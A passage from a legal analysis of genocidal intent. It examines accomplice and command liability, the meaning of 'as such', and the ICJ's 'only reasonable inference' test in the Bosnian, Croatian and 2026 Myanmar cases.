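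The Lebanon tribunal's objection is more relevant here, because it concerns crimes that require a special intent. The tribunal defended the doctrine for ordinary crimes. In its example, a gang agrees to rob a bank with fake guns. One robber sees another secretly bring a real gun, says nothing, and carries on. If the robber with the real gun kills a cashier, the tribunal thought it fair to hold the one who saw it responsible for murder, since he foresaw the danger and could have warned the others or dropped out.

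Terrorism requires a special intent, such as an intent to cause panic. The judges of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon thought it would be a "serious legal anomaly" to convict someone of committing terrorism without that intent. They would treat a person who merely foresaw the attack as an accomplice at most. *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Issues Landmark Ruling on Definition of Terrorism* (Scharf, 2011) describes this as a departure from the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals (ICTY and ICTR), which allowed convictions for committing genocide and persecution without the special intent those crimes require.

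The Lebanon tribunal could not try anyone for genocide, so its ruling did not bind courts that could. Its reasoning is still persuasive. If specific intent distinguishes genocide from other crimes, a court should not call someone who lacks it a perpetrator of genocide. But the tribunal's alternative is generous to prosecutors, since Krstić was convicted as an accomplice because he knew of the others' intent, not because he foresaw that they might form it.

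The dispute may matter less in practice than in theory. According to the Lebanon judges, the ICTY's appeal judges had upheld or entered only four convictions under the doctrine after a full trial. None of the four was for genocide.

### What a superior had reason to know

Superiors can be held responsible on an even lower mental standard. Under the ICTY's statute, a superior was liable if he knew or had reason to know that his subordinates were about to commit a crime or had committed one, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or punish them. The Rome Statute applies a "should have known" standard to military commanders. Civilian superiors, such as company managers, can be liable only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

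Scharf describes the standard for commanders as negligence, and notes that the ICTY and ICTR allowed it for crimes of specific intent. A general who never reads his reports could therefore be convicted in connection with a genocide he has not thought about. If courts apply the logic of the Brđanin decision, however, he must at least have had reason to know of the killers' genocidal intent as well as the killings.

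This is easiest to justify if the general is being punished for neglecting his duty to control his troops, not for sharing their crime. The appeal judges in Krstić considered command responsibility but thought aiding and abetting described Krstić's guilt better. As a commander, he could have done no more than report the use of his troops to his superiors, who had ordered the executions.

### Somebody has to seek the destruction

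All these routes depend on a genocide that somebody else commits. On the purpose reading, at least one other person must therefore have sought the group's destruction. The Convention also punishes conspiracy, incitement and attempts, but for these the defendant must have the intent himself.

The person with the purpose need not do the killing. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. If the chairman has an unsuspecting driver empty a tanker of poison into the river, only the chairman commits genocide.

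The engineer who builds the pipe is guilty of aiding and abetting under the ICTY's rule, because he makes a substantial contribution and knows what the chairman wants. He has to know the chairman's purpose, so he would not be guilty if he knew everyone on the river would die but believed the chairman only wanted cheap waste disposal. If he learns of that purpose halfway through the work, only the help he gives afterward counts.

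The case against the engineer would be less certain at the ICC. If only the chairman wants the people dead, there is probably no "group of persons acting with a common purpose", so the rule on contributing to a group crime would not apply. Prosecutors would then have to show that the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A court might find that purpose in someone who designed the pipe to carry poison to the villages, but probably not in an accountant who paid the invoices. If several directors shared the chairman's aim, the accountant's knowledge could be enough.

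In the original mine director's company, by contrast, nobody wants the people on the river to die. His engineer, his accountant and the board may all know that the poison will kill those people, but none of them is helping anyone who seeks to destroy them. Extended joint criminal enterprise would not make them liable for genocide, even if they had all agreed to dump the waste illegally, because they foresee that a people will be destroyed but not that a colleague will act with genocidal intent.

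They could still be guilty of murder or of helping to commit it. If one director wrote in an email that he wanted the river people dead, any colleague who read it and kept working could then be guilty of aiding genocide.

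## Targeting a group "as such" and destroying everyone

The definition of genocide requires an intent to destroy a group "as such". A killer who sought his victims' deaths may rely on those two words to argue that he did not care what nation or religion the victims belonged to and would have killed anyone else in their place. This defence differs from the mine director's, who can say that he did not seek anyone's death.

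Courts have read "as such" to require that the killer choose his victims because they belong to the group, and that he attack the group itself through them. The International Law Commission said the target is the group as "a separate and distinct entity". Suppose a gang robs and murders members of a small immigrant community because they tend to carry cash. The gang chooses its victims by their membership, but it wants their money and isn't trying to destroy the community.

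In Rwanda, by contrast, some killers attacked people outside the group they wanted to destroy. They murdered Hutu political opponents, perhaps because they thought this was necessary to destroy the Tutsi. IRMCT's *Targeted / protected group*, a case-law digest from the body that took over the remaining work of the ICTY and ICTR, quotes the 2007 appeal judgment on these killings. The judges held that the killings were not acts of genocide, even if the killers had that reason, because the victims were not Tutsi and political opponents are not a protected group.

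### Must membership be the only reason?

Eliézer Niyitegeka, a minister in Rwanda's interim government in 1994, led attacks on Tutsi refugees in the Bisesero hills. The ICTR convicted him of genocide. He argued on appeal that "as such" means "solely", so killing people because they were thought to be the enemy or the enemy's supporters would not be genocide.

The ICTR's appeal judges rejected this in July 2004. They held that membership of the group must be a reason for choosing the victims, but need not be the only one. In their view, the words "as such" distinguish mass murder from crimes that target a particular group because of its nationality, race, ethnicity or religion. Under Niyitegeka's reading, a government could avoid the charge of genocide by declaring a people hostile before killing them. According to the trial judges, Niyitegeka himself had urged an audience to join forces against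 "the enemy", by which he meant the Tutsi.

The judges also said that the drafters had chosen "as such" to reconcile delegates who wanted the definition to include motives with those who did not. The drafting was less orderly than this implies. Greenawalt recounts that just after the vote in 1948, the delegate of Siam said the words could mean "in that" the group is a national, racial, religious or political one, or "because" it is. He preferred "in that", which specifies the kind of group that must be targeted without addressing the killer's reasons. The ICTR's interpretation is closer to "because".

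The militia leader meets the ICTR's test if he hunts people down because they belong to the group, for example because any surviving member could claim the land. The case against him would be weaker if he killed whoever lived above the ore, including traders from elsewhere.

Under a stricter interpretation, a court might acquit him either way. Tams, Berster and Schiffbauer (2014), in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, argue that the intent to destroy must arise only from motives based on the group's nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. Wanting ore is not such a motive. Their interpretation seems too narrow, because it would excuse people who exterminate a group for profit, and the tribunals have repeatedly held that a personal motive does not rule out genocidal intent.

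### From all to each

The meaning of "as such" is less clear when someone kills so indiscriminately that whole peoples disappear. One argument is that whoever seeks the end of all people seeks the end of every nation, since no nation can survive without members. The opposing argument is that someone who is indifferent to nationality targets no nation as such, just as a landlord who evicts all his tenants to sell the building doesn't target the Catholics among them.

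Suppose a colonel tests an illegal weapon in a remote basin, and everyone there sees it. About 30,000 hill people and 10,000 lake people live in the basin. Apart from a few students in the capital, neither group has members anywhere else. To keep the test secret, the colonel uses gas to kill everyone in the basin.

He seeks all 40,000 deaths as a means to secrecy, so he can't call them a side effect. He might say that he meant to kill each of the hill people but not to destroy them as a group. That claim is about as weak as the cavers' claim that they meant only to blow a man to pieces, but not to kill him. So the argument from all to each gives a court good grounds for finding that he intended to destroy both groups.

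But it doesn't show that he targeted them as such. He leaves the students alone because they saw nothing, and he kills a visiting tax inspector who belongs to neither people. He chooses his victims because they are witnesses, regardless of their ethnicity. Under the ICTR's interpretation, he is guilty of murder and extermination, but probably not of genocide.

Now suppose the colonel wants the basin as a permanent testing range. Both peoples regard it as their ancestral home, and he expects any survivors to come back and claim it. So he sends agents to kill the students too, but lets the tax inspector leave. He still has no preference between the hill people and the lake people, but he now kills people because they belong to one or the other. He probably commits genocide against both.

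If he feared a claim only from the lake people and killed the hill people because he couldn't confine the gas, he would probably commit genocide only against the lake people.

A court would have to consider each people separately. The ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milomir Stakic* (2006) concerned a leading Bosnian Serb official in the municipality of Prijedor in 1992. The prosecutors argued that the target of the alleged genocide was "non-Serbs", but the appeal judges held that the prosecutors had to prove their case separately for Bosnian Muslims and Bosnian Croats. The judges reasoned that the Convention protects groups with an identity of their own, and that people do not acquire a shared identity merely by not being Serbs.

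The prosecutors had relied on a UN commission of experts, which considered a case where group A wants to destroy everyone outside it, namely groups B, C and D. The commission suggested treating all the victims as one larger group. The ICTY judges thought this required proof that each smaller group was itself protected and targeted. Like "non-Serbs", "everyone in the basin" is not a protected group, so prosecutors would still have to prove genocidal intent towards each people.

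If the colonel killed the hill people and carefully spared the lake people, that would be strong evidence of genocide. Killing both is worse, but it gives him a better defence to that charge. He could still face a long sentence for extermination, which does not depend on the victims' ethnicity. A court should also be slow to believe that he was indifferent to their ethnicity, because perpetrators often choose a place for the people who live there. He might have picked this basin for his test because he thought its inhabitants' lives mattered less.

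Someone who wanted to kill everybody on earth would be harder to classify than the colonel. Like the colonel when he kills witnesses, this person does not need to know which nation anyone belongs to. But the colonel can let the students live, while this person fails if anyone survives, so the end of every nation is part of his aim.

That is probably enough for genocidal intent if "as such" means "in that", as the Siamese delegate thought, but probably not if it means "because", since the perpetrator chooses his victims for being human. The ICTR's case law supports acquittal, although the judges were not considering anything like this. Lemkin's reason for protecting groups supports conviction. He thought that destroying a nation deprives the world of what that nation would have contributed, and a person who kills everyone destroys every nation's future.

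Whether humanity as a whole is a protected group is disputed. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues that "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, is not a special case of genocide and needs its own convention. Anyone who wants to treat humanity as a protected group has to fit it into the Genocide Convention's closed list of such groups.

### Selection and the knowledge reading

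Requiring knowledge instead of purpose would not solve this problem, because Greenawalt's standard still requires a campaign that targets members of a protected group. The colonel who kills witnesses knows that both peoples will disappear, but his campaign does not target anyone for belonging to them. His knowledge would not make him guilty of genocide, even though he has intentionally killed almost every member of both.

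Supporters of the knowledge reading could drop the requirement of selection. Their standard would then cover the mine director as well as the colonel, but the words "as such" would add very little. Lars Berster, who wrote the commentary on this part of the Convention in the book by Tams and colleagues, thinks the words count against any knowledge standard. He argues that a motive can lead someone to adopt a goal but can't lead them to know something, so if "as such" refers to the killer's motives, the intent must be a goal.

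This is a good objection to a standard that requires only knowledge. It is weaker against Greenawalt, who can reply that "as such" describes how the campaign selects its victims. But that reply works only because Greenawalt keeps the requirement that excludes indiscriminate destruction.

Berster also compares the Convention's texts in its five official languages, which have equal authority. The English, French and Spanish words for "intent" can cover foresight, but the Russian text means "with the aim of destroying", and the Chinese term also implies a goal. Purpose is therefore the only meaning that fits all five. This argument is stronger than one based on the English wording alone.

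Berster's evidence from the drafting is weaker. In 1948 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 36 to 11 against a proposal that would have required the acts to result in a group's destruction, whether or not the killer desired it. Berster regards the proposal as an early knowledge standard. But he admits that its supporters did not explain it clearly, and they may have been thinking mainly about whether genocide required a group to perish.

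### Bombing and Vietnam

The drafters had just lived through a war in which air forces destroyed whole cities. New Zealand's delegate and others feared that a definition without motives might make such bombing count as genocide. Greenawalt records that Kaeckenbeeck, the Belgian delegate, thought the draft's reference to intent was not enough to separate genocide from other crimes. He complained that other delegates were confusing intention with acts and their consequences. Demesmin of Haiti suggested leaving motive out of the definition and using it to choose the court. An international tribunal would try killers with genocidal motives, and national courts would try the rest.

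The committee adopted "as such" instead, but those words give bomber crews little protection against a charge of genocide. An air force at war usually chooses a city because it belongs to the enemy nation, so nationality is one of its reasons. After the Niyitegeka appeal, it would be no defence to add that the inhabitants were also attacked because they were the enemy. The main reason ordinary bombing is not genocide is that the commanders want the other side to surrender, not to be destroyed. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ likewise considered genocide relevant only if their use involved intent towards a group as such.

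Sartre's claim at the Russell Tribunal that American policy in Vietnam presupposed genocide raised the same issues. The claim has some merit when an army fights guerrillas who live among villagers and depend on them. If commanders decide that they can only get rid of the guerrillas by getting rid of the villagers, the villagers' deaths are a means to that end rather than a side effect.

It would still be hard to show that the Americans were targeting the Vietnamese as such, because they were fighting alongside a South Vietnamese government and army. The Americans often chose areas to attack because they thought the people there supported the communists, and the Convention does not protect political groups. A prosecutor could answer that the villagers of one region are "part" of a national group, but would have to show that the Americans attacked them at least partly because they were Vietnamese.

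Many of Sartre's critics were also appalled by how the United States was fighting. If Bedau was right that the charge was weak under any theory of intent, it would have been weak under a knowledge standard too. The legal scholar Richard Falk agreed that the charge was implausible under what he called an "Indictment Model", meant for criminal prosecutions. But he suggested the United States might still be liable under a looser "Responsibility Model" of political and moral obligation.

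Falk's distinction is useful because it lets people hold a government responsible for what its war did to a nation without proving anyone's intent. But it also gives "genocide" two meanings, and a government accused under the looser one can truthfully reply that it has not committed the crime.

### The ICC's additional element

On a literal reading, the Convention's definition can also cover crimes that seem too small to be genocide. *Rethinking the 'Crime of Mens Rea'* (Kim 2016) discusses an example from the legal scholar George Fletcher, in which a man in New Haven who wants at least some of the world's Chinese people wiped out kills the first two Chinese men he sees on the street. Like Ambos's white racist, he seems to have committed genocide. The Convention doesn't require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, as the definition of crimes against humanity does.

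The ICC's Elements of Crimes also require that the killing or other act either belong to "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group or be something that "could itself effect such destruction". The New Haven man's conduct meets neither condition, since nobody else is attacking Chinese people and two murders could not destroy the group.

Kim argues that judges already considered the scale of the crimes without saying so. The ICTY convicted people of genocide only over Srebrenica. Kim thinks Jelisić's trial judges acquitted him of genocide because they saw no larger genocide around him, even though his own words and actions showed the intent. Kim would look for intent in the collective campaign instead of in each killer's mind, and would treat only high-level figures as principals.

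The words "could itself effect such destruction" cover a single attack powerful enough to destroy a group. *Genocide, Crimes against Humanity and War Crimes*, a chapter on how these crimes apply to nuclear weapons, notes that one nuclear attack might meet this test if enough of the group lived close together. The attack would only have to be capable of destroying a substantial part of the group, whether or not it did so. The attacker would also have to aim at members of the group and intend to destroy the group.

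The colonel's gas and the mine director's poison both meet this test, because each could destroy a people without any wider pattern of attacks. But the test is an additional requirement, so the user's intent must still be proved, however powerful the weapon.

The ICC's judges are to decide case by case what, if anything, the accused must know about this context. Suppose a man wants to destroy a people and pours what he thinks is a weak poison into their wells, hoping that others will follow his example. If the poison turned out to be strong enough to kill them all, the judges would have to decide whether it matters that he didn't know this.

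## How the ICJ infers intent: Bosnia and Croatia

People who set out to destroy a group seldom say so in public, and a government accused of genocide usually has another explanation for what its forces did, so judges have to infer intent from conduct. They look at the commanders' orders, whom the soldiers spared, and whether the soldiers pursued people who escaped.

A state also has no mind of its own. According to the article *Where is my mind?*, the ICJ looks for intent in the individuals who committed the genocide. Their intent becomes the state's if the law treats their conduct as the state's, for instance because they are soldiers in its army.

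### The Bosnian case

Bosnia and Herzegovina went to the ICJ in 1993, during a war in which Bosnian Serb forces were killing Muslims and driving them from their homes. It argued that Serbia, which backed those forces, was responsible for genocide across the country. The court gave its judgment in 2007.

Bosnia argued that it only had to show its claims were more likely true than not, because the case was about a broken treaty, not a crime. Serbia argued for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ICJ (2007) adopted neither phrase and held that charges of exceptional gravity against a state require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and that the judges must be "fully convinced".

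Bosnia could not see some of the evidence because Serbia, citing military secrecy, had blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's documents. Bosnia asked the judges to obtain the full text, but they declined, observing that Bosnia already had extensive material, especially from the ICTY.

The closest thing to a written plan was a list of six "strategic goals" that the president of the Bosnian Serb assembly issued in May 1992. The first was to separate as a state from the other two ethnic communities. Two years later Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb president, described that goal in words that Bosnia translated as to "drive our enemies by the force of war from their homes" and Serbia translated as "to free the homes from the enemy". The judges thought that even Bosnia's version did not necessarily show an intent to destroy the Muslims, because the Bosnian Serb leaders could get the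 larger state they wanted by expelling them.

Bosnia also argued that the pattern of atrocities itself showed intent, since Serb forces had treated Muslims in much the same way across many towns and camps. The judges found this argument too broad. They wrote that, without a general plan, particular circumstances must convincingly show the intent, and that a pattern of conduct is evidence of it only if the pattern is "such that it could only point to the existence of such intent".

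They added that the ICTY had convicted no one of genocide outside Srebrenica, and that its prosecutors had withdrawn some genocide charges in plea agreements. The acquittals carry some weight, because the judges in each case had heard at least the prosecution's evidence. However, the ICTY's appeal judges had found fault with Jelisić's acquittal. The plea agreements are much weaker evidence, since a prosecutor may drop a charge just to secure a guilty plea.

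The judges did find genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. They accepted the ICTY's conclusion that the intent to destroy arose only around 12 or 13 July, after the town had fallen and the army's aim had changed from capturing it to killing its men.

openDemocracy published a commentary that called this result perverse. Its author saw Srebrenica as the culmination of everything that had gone before and found no good reason to think that the intent first appeared there. The criticism is fair to the extent that judges who look at atrocities one at a time may miss what connects them. But people can also move from expelling a population to destroying it, and the killings at Srebrenica were harder to explain as expulsion. The army already held the prisoners and could have bussed them out, as it did the women and children.

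The court held by 13 votes to 2 that Serbia itself had not committed genocide. It found that the Bosnian Serb army was not part of the Serbian state, and that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed or controlled the massacre. But it held that Serbia had broken its duties to prevent genocide and to cooperate fully with the ICTY (Palassis 2017). Serbia had also broken its duty to punish genocide by not handing over General Mladić, whom the ICTY wanted to try.

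A state can break the duty to prevent genocide without sharing the killers' intent. It does so if it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide and did not do what it reasonably could to stop it. But the state is responsible only if someone commits the genocide, so this duty, like the rules on accomplices, still depends on another person's intent.

### The Croatian case

Croatia sued Serbia over the war of 1991 to 1995, in which the Yugoslav army and local Serb forces seized about a third of Croatia. Serbia accepted that armed groups had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity against Croats, but denied that those groups had meant to destroy the Croats. It also brought a counter-claim about Croatia's treatment of Serbs in 1995.

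Croatia asked the court to soften its 2007 rule that a pattern must be one that "could only" point to genocide. Croatia considered this too restrictive, since a state might escape responsibility by suggesting any barely possible explanation. It preferred a formula from an ICTY trial judgment, which required genocidal intent to be the only *reasonable* inference. The court replied in the ICJ's *Application of Genocide Convention* (2015) that the two rules were the same. It said that reasonableness had always been implicit in the 2007 rule, and that it was "necessary and sufficient" for intent to destroy to be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn from the acts in question".

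This is the "only reasonable inference" test, which Blanchard (2026) traces to the ICTY and ICTR. The word "reasonable" matters because a lawyer can nearly always think of an innocent explanation that is logically possible.

Croatia listed 17 factors that it said revealed the intent. They ranged from the ideology of a "Greater Serbia" to the white ribbons that Croats had to wear on their arms under occupation. The judges thought five were most important:

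- the scale and systematic nature of the attacks;
- casualties and damage far beyond what military necessity could justify;
- the singling out of Croats, while attackers left local Serbs alone;
- the number of Croats dead or missing as a proportion of the local population;
- the nature and severity of the injuries.

The judges agreed that the attacks followed a pattern. Typically the army surrounded a village, shelled it and demanded its weapons. Serb paramilitaries then entered, killed or abused some of the inhabitants, and looted and burned houses. Finally, the occupiers forced out the remaining Croats.

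But the last step of the pattern suggested another explanation. The ICTY had found that the Serb leaders wanted an ethnically Serb territory and used violence to make everyone else leave. It estimated that 80,000 to 100,000 people had fled one Serb-held region, Krajina, within a year. The judges agreed that the forces had killed and injured Croats to drive the rest away, not to destroy the group.

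In both cases the ICJ said that expulsion can accompany genocide and may be a sign of genocidal intent. Expulsion can also be one of the five prohibited acts if the perpetrators calculate that the conditions they impose will destroy the group. It depends on whether they want to destroy the group or only drive it out. The drafters of the Convention had rejected a proposal to add to the list measures that force a group to abandon its homes.

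The judges then asked whether the attackers had used their opportunities to kill. The attackers had evacuated many civilians from the town of Vukovar and held some captured fighters as prisoners of war. Croatia said that 12,500 Croats had died, which Serbia disputed. Even by Croatia's figure, about 0.7% of the 1.7 to 1.8 million Croats living in the regions concerned had died.

That comparison is useful, but it depends heavily on the choice of population. To prove genocide, Croatia had to show an intent to destroy a "substantial" part of the Croats, so it had a reason to define the targeted part broadly. But a broader definition lowered the proportion killed. That proportion would have been much higher in Vukovar and the surrounding villages alone, but the Croats living there might not have been a substantial part of the group.

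In one of the worst incidents, Serb forces took prisoners from Vukovar's hospital to a farm at Ovčara after the city fell, beat them, and murdered about 200. The ICTY found that the attackers had beaten them as punishment for serving, or supposedly serving, in the Croatian forces. In the ICJ's view, the attackers therefore targeted them as military enemies, not as Croats. The ICTR held in Niyitegeka's appeal that a killer who calls a whole people "the enemy" can still be targeting them as a people, so this explanation would not always work. It is more plausible at Ovčara, where the attackers believed their particular victims had fought against them.

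Serbia's counter-claim concerned Operation Storm, the offensive in which Croatia retook Krajina in August 1995. Unusually, Serbia had a transcript of Croatia's leaders planning it. At a meeting on the island of Brioni, President Franjo Tudjman said Croatia must strike so hard that "the Serbs will to all practical purposes disappear".

The judges read the rest of the sentence, in which he explained that areas the army did not take at once must surrender within days. They thought he was describing a military objective. They said the transcript showed at most that Croatia's leaders expected most Serb civilians to flee, were satisfied with that and wanted to encourage it. That fell far short of an intent to destroy them.

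The judges were convinced that soldiers on both sides had killed and seriously harmed members of a protected group, but not that anyone had done so with intent to destroy the group. They rejected Croatia's claim by 15 votes to 2 and Serbia's unanimously.

### How the test works

The judges' reasoning in the Croatian case suggests these steps:

1. Establish what happened and whether the acts form a pattern.
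2. List the explanations that could account for it.
3. Discard any explanation that the evidence does not reasonably support.
4. See whether every remaining explanation includes an intent to destroy the group.

At the third step, a state that relies on another aim should have to show how that aim accounts for the killings themselves. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* argues that an aim such as fighting terrorists may explain why soldiers were in an area and attacked insurgents there, but not why they systematically killed civilians.

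The fourth step allows for mixed aims. Opinio Juris' *Genocidal Intent in Armed Conflict* (2025) points out that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the perpetrator's only intent. At Srebrenica, the Bosnian Serb leaders wanted both the territory and the destruction of the community that lived there. A desire for territory is therefore a rival explanation only if the perpetrators wanted the land without seeking to destroy the people on it.

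Suppose an army burns forty villages that belong to a mountain people, kills 6,000 of the inhabitants and chases 50,000 across the border. After hearing all the evidence, the judges might consider three explanations, with these invented probabilities:

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| The army meant to destroy a substantial part of the people, whatever else it wanted | 60% |
| The army meant only to drive the people out, and killed to frighten them | 39% |
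| Soldiers ran amok without orders | 1% |

The judges rule out the last explanation because the attacks followed the same sequence in all forty villages, but they can't rule out expulsion, since the army let most of the people cross the border. Genocide is the most likely explanation, and a 60% probability would be enough to win an ordinary civil case in many countries. But genocide is not the only reasonable inference, so the test is not met.

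Now suppose a witness produces an order to mine the border crossings before the attack. If an army that wanted to destroy the people would be 20 times as likely to give that order as one that wanted only to expel them, the odds of destruction against expulsion rise from 60:39 to 1,200:39. The probability of genocide is then about 97%. The judges would still have to decide whether the other 3% is a reasonable possibility.

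The ICJ has never set a percentage threshold for inferring intent, and its judges do not assign probabilities to explanations. They ask whether the evidence gives them good reason to take an alternative explanation seriously, and two careful judges might disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact.

The test also makes genocide hard to prove when there are few victims. The ICJ said that, without direct proof, the acts must be on a scale that shows an intent to destroy the group, not just to attack some people for belonging to it. The white racist in Ambos's example can commit genocide by killing one person, but a court could hardly infer his intent from that killing alone.

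### Meaning, certainty and inference

Arguments about these judgments often mix up three questions:

- What does "intent" mean? Courts require that the perpetrator seek the group's destruction.
- How sure must the judges be? The ICJ requires them to be fully convinced.
- What may they infer from conduct? They may infer intent to destroy only if no other reasonable explanation remains.

Suppose the mine director wrote in his diary every evening that he was sorry about the people on the river and wanted only the ore. If the diary is genuine, the judges can be fully convinced of what he knew and wanted without having to infer it. A lower standard of proof would not help the prosecution, because his guilt depends entirely on what "intent" means.

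The militia leader who poisons the same river benefits from leaving no records. He is guilty of genocide on any reading of intent, but under the purpose reading, a court that cannot tell him from the director must acquit him.

The meaning of intent also determines which other explanations could rebut an inference of intent. If knowledge were enough, an army could not rebut it by showing that it wanted only to drive people out, because it might have known that they would die on the way. It would have to point to evidence that it did not know. This would probably not have changed the result in the Croatian case, where most of the people survived, but it would completely change the mine director's case, since nobody could reasonably infer that he thought the poison was harmless.

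### Is this criminal proof under another name?

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges at the ICTY and ICTR applied that standard to circumstantial evidence by asking whether guilt was the only reasonable conclusion. If an innocent explanation is also reasonable, there is reasonable doubt.

The ICC's appeal judges relied on the same logic in the al-Bashir case. They held that requiring genocidal intent to be the only reasonable conclusion amounts to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is too high a standard for an arrest warrant.

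The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide and avoids the criminal-law phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". According to its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), states' obligations under the Convention "are not of a criminal nature". But Marko Milanovic, writing for EJIL: Talk!, thinks the two standards were indistinguishable in practice in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. That seems right, because it is hard to imagine judges being fully convinced that a state committed genocide while having a reasonable doubt about it.

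The parties in the Myanmar case argued about this in January 2026. Adnan, in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ*, recounts that The Gambia's lawyer, Philippe Sands, did not want the court to use the criminal standard of proof, while Myanmar's lawyers said The Gambia was avoiding that standard because it could not meet it. Both sides nevertheless accepted the "only reasonable inference" test. If that test is how criminal courts check for reasonable doubt, The Gambia had conceded most of what Myanmar wanted.

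A criminal court has to establish what one defendant intended, and it has a prosecutor with investigators. The ICJ depends largely on the evidence the two states give it, and the accused state has a strong reason to withhold evidence. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the ICJ could also draw on the records of years of ICTY trials. A state that sues before any such trials have taken place has to meet a similar standard without those records.

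### Is the test too strict?

Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, one of the two judges who voted for Croatia in 2015, argued in a long dissent that the majority had set the threshold for genocidal intent too high. In his view, because the case concerned a state's responsibility, the court should have relied less on criminal law and more on the approach of human rights courts, which may shift the burden of proof when a government controls the evidence. He thought the pattern of killing, torture, rape and destruction was enough to prove intent.

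He also warned that people who commit genocide can almost always say they were fighting a war. Opinio Juris cites his dissent for the point that genocide may itself be a means to a military result. This point is a good answer to the claim that a military aim is a complete defence. It is less effective against the majority's reasoning about Croatia, because the majority relied mainly on evidence that the attackers wanted the Croats to leave and had let many live.

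Shifting the burden of proof would be a larger change. Croatia asked for something like this, arguing that Serbia was in the best position to explain what had happened in territory it controlled. The ICJ replied that Serbia did not have to prove that there had been no genocide. It would be risky to find genocide because a state had failed to explain itself, but the judges could more readily hold the withholding of a particular document against a state.

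In November 2023, six states made a more modest proposal when they intervened in the Myanmar case. In a joint declaration, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom accepted the "only reasonable inference" test but asked the court not to apply it so strictly that findings of genocide became nearly impossible. They stressed the word "reasonable", arguing that the judges should weigh the evidence and filter out unreasonable explanations before comparing the rest.

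This is a sensible reading of what the court wrote in 2015, and it requires no change in the law. But it doesn't specify which explanations are reasonable. Adnan argues that the test favours the accused state because another explanation, such as counter-terrorism, collateral damage or a loss of control over troops, is nearly always available. He also says that deciding whether an explanation is reasonable is partly a value judgment.

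There are still good reasons for a strict rule. A finding of genocide is among the gravest a court can make about a state, and the damage from a wrong one is hard to repair. A looser rule would also class many violent expulsions as genocide, since killing some people to frighten the rest into leaving looks much like the start of an attempt to kill everyone. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, criticise the court's latest judgment for blurring the line between genocide, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and doubt that this will strengthen the Convention's protection.

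But a strict standard has worse consequences at the ICJ than in a criminal court, because a state that fails to prove genocidal intent can't turn to a charge that is easier to prove. Croatia got no ruling that Serbia was responsible for crimes against humanity, even though Serbia accepted that armed groups had committed them.

The six states' approach deals with this better than a lower standard of proof would. Judges can insist on being fully convinced and also require a government's alternative explanation to account for who died and how. The court kept the "fully conclusive" standard in its 2026 judgment on Myanmar, as EJIL: Talk! notes, and still found that Myanmar had committed genocide.

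## What the 2026 Myanmar judgment changed

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya of northern Rakhine. It was the first such finding against a state. The Gambia had brought the case in 2019 (Becker and Trapp 2026, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*).

The judges disagreed mainly about whether The Gambia had proved intent. The majority found that Myanmar's forces had sought to destroy part of the group, and it seems to have inferred this more readily than the court did in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. It did not decide that knowledge alone is enough for genocidal intent.

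### What the army did

On 25 August 2017, fighters from the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA) attacked about thirty police posts and an army base. The army responded with its "clearance operations", in which at least 10,000 people died and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. AFP's *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court* (2026) reports that the judges found that soldiers had killed and raped Rohingya, destroyed their settlements and committed violence against children.

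In the ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026), the judges looked most closely at three villages, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, and more briefly at seven other places. UN investigators had reported that soldiers in Min Gyi trapped villagers on a riverbank and shot the men, then took women and girls to nearby houses, raped them and set the houses on fire. The judges then considered what the operations had in common, including attacks on people who were running away.

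Marko Milanovic notes in EJIL: Talk! that most of the killings in the case were of people the army already had in its power. That makes a military explanation harder to believe. A soldier who shoots villagers on a riverbank can't claim he was aiming at fighters next door, as a gunner who hits a family might.

The number of deaths does not by itself explain why Myanmar lost when Serbia had won. By the court's minimum figures, the dead were about 1.4% of the Rohingya who died or fled. In the Croatian case, they were about 0.7% of the Croats in the regions concerned, by Croatia's own count. The comparison is rough because the percentages are based on different kinds of population, but most of the group survived in both cases. The judges therefore needed other evidence that the army wanted to destroy the Rohingya and not just drive them out.

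### Proof without a tribunal

This time the ICJ had no earlier findings by an international criminal tribunal to use, a difficulty Adnan had pointed out before the judgment. It relied instead on witness testimony, some of it given in person, and on reports from two UN bodies.

One body was a fact-finding mission, which needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that something had happened. The judges thought this lower standard called for some caution, but Milanovic reports that they found the mission's methods rigorous and its work generally more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. The other body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, collects evidence to the criminal standard, and the judges gave its reports considerable weight.

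Judge Charlesworth had invited her colleagues to rethink the "fully conclusive" standard of proof, but they kept it. Milanovic disagrees with her that the standard is unique to genocide, and thinks the ICJ would apply it equally to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

The judges were probably right to use the mission's reports despite its lower standard of proof. A court can examine the interviews and satellite images behind a report and become more certain of an event than the mission needed to be. But this evidence shows what soldiers did more clearly than why they did it, which the judges still had to infer.

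### The same definition

Each party chose one of the judges for this case. The Gambia chose Navi Pillay, who had been a trial judge in *Akayesu*, where the purpose reading began. Myanmar chose Claus Kress, who has argued in his academic work that something short of purpose is enough for low-level perpetrators.

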